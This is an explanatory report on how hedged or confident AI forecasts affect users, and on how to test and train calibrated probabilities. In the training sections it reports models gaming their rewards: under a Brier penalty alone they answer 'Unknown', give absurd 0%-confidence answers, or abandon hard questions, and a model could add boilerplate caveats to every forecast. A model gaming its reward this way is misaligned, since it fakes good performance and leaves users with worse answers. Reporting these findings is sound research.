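A hedge can make readers more careful even when it is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones.

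| Group | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges reduced participants' agreement with the AI by about six percentage points and raised their accuracy by nine. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from questions the AI got wrong, although participants still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

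One reason is that the hedges prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves on 34% of questions with a hedged answer and 23% of the others. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found in a fact-checking study that participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice (correlation 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (correlation −0.29).

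The benefit also depended on how often the AI was wrong. Among participants who saw impersonal hedges, a hedge lowered accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, hedges placed at random would stop helping once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would lower users' accuracy by about nine points. For first-person hedges, the break-even point would be roughly 70%.

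These figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions, and people would probably treat a more reliable system differently. But they show why the result can't justify adding hedges to every forecast from a strong model. When a model is usually right, hedges do more good than harm only if they appear mostly on its weaker forecasts.

### Whether overconfident advice harms forecasters

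Quiz experiments suggest that confident wording leads people to accept wrong answers. The main experiment with real forecasts makes it less clear that such wording harms people overall. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of commercial flights on a given day. Participants could consult an AI assistant.

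One group had a GPT-4 Turbo assistant told to reason like a superforecaster, and a second had the same model told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 Turbo assistants for forecasts directly, the overconfident one was further from the truth on all six questions. Its errors ranged from 13% to 471%, compared with 4% to 55% for the superforecasting one.

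Yet people with the overconfident assistant made forecasts with 28% less error than the control group. Those with the careful assistant had 24% less, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question.

| | Control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
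| Average error, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the median forecast, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Error of the median forecast, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The Bitcoin question strongly affected the results. It asked for the network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power, which some participants seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The true number was enormous, and the overconfident assistant's users happened to give much higher numbers than everyone else. Without this question, the careful assistant did better than the overconfident one. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so this comparison is less reliable than the original one.

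Even with the Bitcoin question excluded, the overconfident assistant reduced people's average error but made the group's median forecast less accurate than the control group's. A likely explanation is that many people had little idea of the right order of magnitude. Any number from a capable model would stop some of them from making wild guesses, which account for most of the average error. But a biased number would also pull typical forecasts away from the truth, making the median less accurate.

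The experiment is good evidence that people can benefit more from an overconfident assistant than from a weak one that offers no forecast. It doesn't show that overconfidence itself is harmless, because the control group had neither a strong model nor numerical advice, and the overconfident assistant's instructions changed its use of base rates as well as its tone. The study also had no group without AI.

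GPT-4 Turbo is also a 2023 model, and it had no internet access. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, so a layperson today may gain more from a model's forecast than these participants did, even if the model is somewhat overconfident. But a reader who has seen a model make many good forecasts has less reason to question the next one.

Researchers could isolate the effect of tone by adapting the forecasting game described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026). In the game, students make a forecast, receive numerical advice and then revise. The paper measures reliance by treating the final forecast as a weighted average of the first forecast and the advice. A student who starts at 40, receives advice of 60 and ends at 55 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. Researchers could give all players the same advice, worded confidently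 for some and cautiously for others, and compare the weights.

### What a wrong percentage costs

Schoenegger and colleagues scored forecasts only by how far they were from the true quantity, so being too sure of a good estimate did not worsen anyone's score. Confidence matters more when someone has to decide whether to act on a forecast.

Suppose a trader can order extra stock for an outdoor festival. The order earns $100 if the festival goes ahead and loses $400 if the organisers cancel it. With a probability p that it goes ahead, the expected profit is:

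expected profit = 100p − 400(1 − p) = 500p − 400

The trader's expected profit on an order is $500 times the probability that the festival goes ahead, minus $400. This is zero at 80%, so ordering is worthwhile only if the probability is higher. If a model gives a 90% chance, the trader orders and expects an average profit of $50. But only 70% of the festivals this model gives a 90% chance go ahead, so the true expected profit is $500 × 0.7 − $400 = −$50. Over 100 such orders, the trader expects to make $5,000 but loses $5,000 on average. A trader who knew the model's record would treat its 90% as 70% and not order.

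The same overconfidence is harmless to people whose thresholds lie outside the range between the true and stated frequencies. The table shows three traders who could each earn $100 but would lose different amounts if the festival did not happen.

| Loss if cancelled | Threshold for ordering | Decision at a stated 90% | Expected profit at 90% | True average profit | Cost of the overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
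| $150 | 60% | Order | $75 | $25 | $0 |
| $400 | 80% | Order | $50 | −$50 | $50 |
| $1,900 | 95% | Don't order | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first trader earns less than expected but was still right to order. The third would not order at either probability. The model's overconfidence changes only the second trader's decision.

An overconfident model can also be better than no model and still lose its user money. If half of all festivals go ahead and the second trader used to order for every one, the trader lost an average of $150 per order. Ordering only when the model states 90% reduces the average loss to $50 per order. The trader does better with this model than without it, but worse than with a calibrated model. The first comparison is closer to the one Schoenegger and colleagues made.

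### What too much caution costs

Underconfidence can cost just as much. If a model gives a 70% chance to festivals that go ahead 90% of the time, the second trader doesn't order and gives up an average profit of $50. A reader who infers too much doubt from a hedge makes the same mistake.

Some hedges greatly reduce how often people rely on an AI's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study, compared opening phrases and found reliance rates of 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These percentages are imprecise, since each probably rests on about 25 judgements (all are multiples of four). But a phrase that makes nearly everyone reject an answer makes them reject correct answers too. Kim and colleagues found a much smaller effect, perhaps because their participants could read the AI's full answer and follow its links.

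People sometimes rely too little on AI even when it doesn't hedge. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study in which participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they were right on only 49.8% of questions, so they would probably have done better by copying it. Participants who were more confident in their initial answer were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. When participants then saw explanations, they became more confident, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

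Readers may also stop paying attention to caveats that appear every time, which would be a sensible response to the boilerplate disclosures described earlier. Nobody seems to have followed readers long enough to find out. The Japanese results are consistent with this, since people gave hedges less weight in the language where hedges are more common, but the reason could be what the words mean in Japanese rather than weariness with them.

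*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) provides more direct evidence that warnings can fail to change behaviour. It reviews an experiment in which 400 people used AI advice to solve logic problems and estimate quantities from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. The review concludes that warnings changed people's awareness more readily than their behaviour. Making advice harder to use could change how much people relied on it overall, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

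*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin showing that an AI's stated confidence affects whether people believe its answer is correct, but that the accuracy they have observed has a stronger effect on whether they accept it. Forecast users have little chance to observe accuracy, because outcomes can take months to arrive.

### Whether numbers reduce trust

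A forecaster might leave out percentages for fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust in the forecast. No experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving lay readers the same AI forecast with and without a number, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received AI advice without an explanation rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. The drop is small, and these ratings did not measure trust in the AI.

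Other studies suggest that expressing uncertainty can help. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others in which showing people an AI's numerical confidence improved their performance. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee that found that people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty.

Trust in one forecast is different from trust in the forecaster. A reader deciding whether to act should rely less on a forecast of 55% than on one of 95%, but a calibrated forecaster deserves the same trust after either. Kim and colleagues' results show that one kind of trust can change without the other. First-person hedges did not significantly change how competent or honest participants thought the AI was, but they lowered participants' willingness to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. The same participants had answered more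 questions correctly than those who saw no hedges. A company that chose its model's wording by asking users which version they wanted to keep using could therefore remove the hedges that had helped them.

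## How to test the signals and make them more dependable

Anyone who keeps a record of a model's forecasts and their outcomes can test its stated probabilities. To improve them, a user can ask the same question several times, a business with a long record can correct the numbers, and a developer can train the model to state better ones. Disclosed data limits need a different test, because an event's outcome doesn't show whether evidence was missing.

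### Checking a record of forecasts

The prompt needs to state which event the probability refers to. "Give the probability that the party keeps its majority" is clearer than "How confident are you?", and avoids the confusion that affected the KalshiBench scores. A tester can check how the model interprets the prompt by also asking about the opposite event. If the model gives 20% for the party keeping its majority, it should give about 80% for the party losing it. A model that answers 80% to both questions is probably stating confidence in its own answer.

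Before anyone knows the outcomes, the tester saves every forecast with its date, model version and prompt. Once the events resolve, they group the forecasts by stated probability and compare that probability with the share of the group's events that happened. For n independent events, each with probability p, that share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Forecasts at 90% | Came true | Standard error | Shortfall in standard errors | Chance of a result this low if calibrated |
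|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 4.2 points | 2.4 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 8 | 9.5 points | 1.1 | 26% |

In both groups, 80% of the forecasts came true, but only the larger group is good evidence of overconfidence. Even there, the degree of overconfidence is unclear, since the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 67% to 89%. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With ten groups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be off by two standard errors or more, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

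Repeated forecasts of one event don't count as separate evidence. If the 50 forecasts covered only 12 or 13 events, with about four similar forecasts of each, the shortfall would be only about 1.2 standard errors.

A business that can't wait for new outcomes can test a model on old questions, provided the model has no access to the answers. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,568 Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. At each forecast date, the model can search only articles published by then. The events must also be more recent than the model's training data, because filtering articles by date doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The test leaves out events whose market odds were already close to certain, so it is a poor test of how a model handles easy questions.

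### Recalibration with a fitted curve

Suppose a business finds that a model's 90% forecasts came true 70% of the time and its 10% forecasts 15% of the time. It also wants to correct forecasts of 60% and 80%, for which it has few outcomes. A common method called Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, a and b:

corrected log odds = a × stated log odds + b

The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 90% has log odds of ln 9, or 2.20. The curve passes through both known points if a is 0.59 and b is −0.44. The business converts each stated probability to log odds, applies the formula and converts the result back to a probability.

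| Stated probability | Log odds | Corrected log odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.37 | 59% |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.21 | 45% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.73 | 15% |

With a real record, software chooses a and b to fit all the past forecasts at once. Dai and colleagues fitted a similar curve to Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts on 1,917 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then tested it on 1,614 later ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 to 0.034, and the Brier score improved from 0.146 to 0.129. The AUROC stayed at 0.723 because a curve that always rises doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

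The correction can also fail on a new type of question. Dai and colleagues fitted curves to the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, and when they applied them to 3,208 Kalshi questions, Qwen3-32B's ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.148. A likely reason is a difference in base rates. If few of the earlier questions resolved "yes", the curve would lower most probabilities, making them too low for questions that resolve "yes" more often.

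Changing the model causes similar trouble, since one model's 90% forecasts may come true as often as another's 75% forecasts. Even a curve fitted to the right model can make forecasts worse if they need little correction. Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.046 to 0.061 for a forecaster that other researchers had already trained on outcomes. A business should therefore fit the curve to older forecasts, check it on newer ones, and repeat both steps when the model or the type of question changes.

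The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, described earlier, can change the order of forecasts because it uses the question as well as the number. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC to 0.742 and lowered Qwen3-32B's ECE on the Kalshi questions to 0.059. But Dai and colleagues trained it on 7,824 resolved questions with human forecasts or market prices, far more than most businesses have.

### Asking the same question many times

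A user with no record of outcomes can ask a model the same question in several separate chats and average the forecasts. When Dai and colleagues averaged ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B, its Brier score improved from 0.158 to 0.143. Ranking also improved, with AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.700, but most of the miscalibration remained, with ECE falling only from 0.111 to 0.097.

The spread of the forecasts also shows how stable a model's estimate is. Answers that range from 40% to 85% suggest a less stable estimate than answers that stay between 62% and 66%. Dai and colleagues found that this spread predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence did, although it distinguished poorly among the most uncertain forecasts. The spread doesn't measure how uncertain the event itself is, since ten forecasts of 50% for a coin toss would have no spread.

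The spread also doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, such as misreading the resolution rule. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The most frequent answer was wrong on 893 questions, and on 729 of those the model never gave the right answer. Cacioli reports a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 for repeated sampling, but that score uses the number of right answers among the ten, which requires an answer key. An ordinary user can count only how many answers agree.

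Asking ten times also takes about ten times as much computation, so Cacioli tried to train the model to state the result of repeated sampling in a single reply. Each training example paired the model's most frequent answer with a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli preregistered the study, committing to the method and success criteria before seeing the results.

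The planned version failed, lowering the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. It used only questions whose most frequent answer was right, so nearly all the examples trained the model to state high confidence.

Cacioli then retrained the model on all 2,000 questions, an unplanned step. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled confidence values reached only 0.501. But the retrained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it put at 5% and 77.1% of those at 95%, so its confidence was still off by about 18 points on average. Accuracy remained low, at 49.7%. The improvement comes from one training run on one small model, so it needs replication.

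### Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Anyone who compares or trains forecasters needs a score that forecasters can't improve by exaggerating their confidence. The average absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome doesn't meet this requirement. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and states a probability of p, the expected absolute error is 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p, which is lowest when p is 100%.

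Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, remove this incentive. The expected Brier score given earlier, for a forecaster who believes q and states p, can be rewritten as:

expected penalty = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, so understating and overstating by the same amount cost the same.

| Stated probability, when the forecaster believes 70% | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
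|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A business that ranked models by absolute error would tend to pick those with exaggerated probabilities. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper but penalizes extreme misses more. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen loses 4.6 points under the logarithmic score and 0.98 under the Brier score. A proper rule rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe, but those probabilities can still be wrong if the forecasters lack evidence.

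### Rewarding calibration during training

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions and the training makes its higher-scoring replies more likely. As explained earlier, the usual right-or-wrong reward ignores stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from it:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% and −0.25 at 50%.

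A model whose answer has a chance p of being right earns the highest average reward, p², by stating p as its confidence. Because p² rises with p, the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first c in the formula, the average reward would be −p(1 − p), and the model could again use the loophole described earlier, earning the maximum reward of zero by giving an absurd answer at 0% confidence.

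Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models exploit this loophole. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Doubling the penalty in Damani and colleagues' formula also lowered accuracy. The average reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on hard questions. On a reading test, its accuracy on the hardest questions was 9.6%, compared with 20.3% under the original formula.

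The problem also affects forecasts whose answer is a name or short phrase. According to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, a model trained on the Brier penalty alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, and adding a reward for right answers cut this to about 4%. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier penalty is enough when the model gives only the probability of "yes", because it can't choose an easier event to forecast.

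Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 reading questions, some of which lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The table compares the results with those of ordinary right-or-wrong training.

| Training reward | Accuracy, reading test | ECE, reading test | ECE, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

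The reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. Calibration error remained large on unfamiliar tests, though it was about half of what it was with ordinary training. Discrimination was also modest. The trained model's Brier score on the reading test was 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for stating 62% for every answer.

Changing the reward, which only a developer can do, helped much more than changing the prompt. A user can ask a model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, but this lowered the ordinarily trained model's ECE on the reading test only from 0.37 to 0.34.

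### Training answers and confidence separately

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward hampers learning. In an overconfident model whose confidence tends to be higher on right answers, training steps that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, while calibration requires confidence to fall. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof that a model earns the highest reward by being both accurate and calibrated, because the conflict arises while an overconfident model is still being trained toward that point.

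Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, has the model write its answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for a right answer trains only the answer text, and a separate reward trains the confidence. On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 60.8% with DCPO and 56.5% with Damani and colleagues' reward. The expected calibration error (ECE) was only slightly lower with DCPO, at 0.128 against 0.139.

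Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is also not a proper scoring rule. It penalizes the absolute distance from a target that mixes the model's success rate on the question with whether this answer was right. Suppose the two parts have equal weight and the model is right 70% of the time. The target is then 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right minimizes the expected penalty by stating 85% rather than 70%, so the reward encourages overconfidence.

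*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* later found a smaller advantage for DCPO. It also tested ReDoubt, which finishes training the model's answers before training its confidence, and a warm-up stage that can come before any of these methods and shows the model equal numbers of examples at every confidence level. The table gives the ECE for Qwen3-8B.

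| Method | Mathematics | Mathematics, after warm-up | Other subjects | Other subjects, after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |

The models trained only on mathematics, so their results on other subjects show how well calibration carries over. Without the warm-up, ReDoubt did best on those subjects, but the warm-up mattered more than the choice among the three methods. Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model states, and these models almost never stated low ones at the start. Cacioli's first attempt failed for a similar reason. A developer with access to a model's activations could instead read confidence from a probe without changing the model's answers, as Sarfati and colleagues did.

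### Whether the training carries over to forecasts

Dai and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to forecast. OpenForecaster-8B, from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, is Qwen3-8B trained with rewards for accuracy and calibration. Future-as-a-label-32B is Qwen3-32B trained with a logarithmic score. The table compares the ECE of the trained and original models, before and after Platt scaling.

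| Forecaster | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B with Platt scaling | 0.094 | 0.146 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.084 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-32B with Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.046 | 0.159 |

On the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, both trained models were much better calibrated than the originals, but Platt scaling achieved much of the same improvement with far less computation. On the Kalshi questions, OpenForecaster kept some of its advantage, while Future-as-a-label was worse calibrated than the model it started from. A developer therefore can't assume that calibration learned on one set of questions will carry over to another.

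Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. Training improved the model's Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events from Forecast-Dojo. Most of these questions have more than two possible outcomes. Applying OpenForecaster's training method to the same model worsened the score to 0.765, although it helped on a second test.

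The researchers then gave the original and trained models identical sets of articles. The trained model scored about 0.06 better, while the articles it had found improved any given model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from estimating probabilities better from the evidence, not from finding better articles.

Their study also shows how a routine training step can undo a proper scoring rule. A widely used algorithm compares each reply's reward with the average for the same question, then divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. Small differences between those forecasts change the Brier penalty four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread removes that difference, so cases where the event doesn't happen count for too little. Under the study's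 formula for large groups of replies, training would pull the model's forecasts towards about 94%. In the experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened their Brier scores, but hardly changed how often the top choice was right.

There is less evidence from real use. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained forecasting agents on live questions for eight days, rewarding them by Brier score once each event resolved, and reports that their forecasts improved. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026) notes that nobody had yet tested OpenForecaster's method in expert tournaments or with real money.

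### Testing disclosures by removing a source

A tester can check a disclosure by running the same question with and without a key source and changing nothing else. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many model failures can be seen only by comparing answers to related inputs. For example, a model's remark that polls are missing may look careful, but it is unreliable if the model also makes it when given the polls.

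The tester records whether the model mentions the missing source and whether its probability moves.

| Caveat about the source | Probability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the source is missing | Moves | The model reports the gap and adjusts for it |
| Only when the source is missing | Stays the same | The model reports the gap but doesn't adjust |
| In neither version | Moves | The model adjusts without telling the reader |
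| In neither version | Stays the same | The model overlooks the gap, or the source doesn't matter |
| In both versions | Either | The caveat is boilerplate |

The tester should remove a source that matters to the forecast and check which way the forecast moves. In the earlier election example, the right forecast without polls was 75%, so removing polls that show the party ahead should lower the forecast from 90% to 75%, and removing polls that show its lead gone should raise it from 40% to 75%. A test that used only favourable polls couldn't distinguish a model that adjusts properly from one that lowers its forecast whenever something is missing. The tester should also remove an irrelevant article from some questions, which should produce neither a caveat nor a change in the forecast.

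Each version needs several runs, because forecasts vary by chance. If forecasts have a standard deviation of six points across runs, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 3.8 points. Five runs per version would then be enough to show a 15-point shift clearly, but not a five-point one.

Testing the caveats requires many questions. Suppose a tester asks 40 questions, each with and without the source, and the caveat appears only without the source on 12, only with it on 2, in both versions on 4 and in neither on 22. The model discloses the gap in 40% of the cases where the source is missing and raises a false alarm in 15% of the cases where it is present, a disclosure ratio of 2.7. If the source made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

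Researchers have already run parts of this test. In *AlphaBet*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.649 with the articles the untrained model found and 0.763 without any articles. Sarfati and colleagues removed single articles and checked whether the forecast and the reasoning changed. Neither study counted caveats about the missing evidence.

A user can run a small version of this test by attaching a document in one chat and withholding it in another, with web search turned off so that the model can't find it online. A business can do the same with the reports it regularly gives a model. A developer could use such pairs in training, but the reward would have to penalize unneeded caveats about missing data as well as omitted ones. Otherwise the model could get the full reward by adding the caveat to every forecast.
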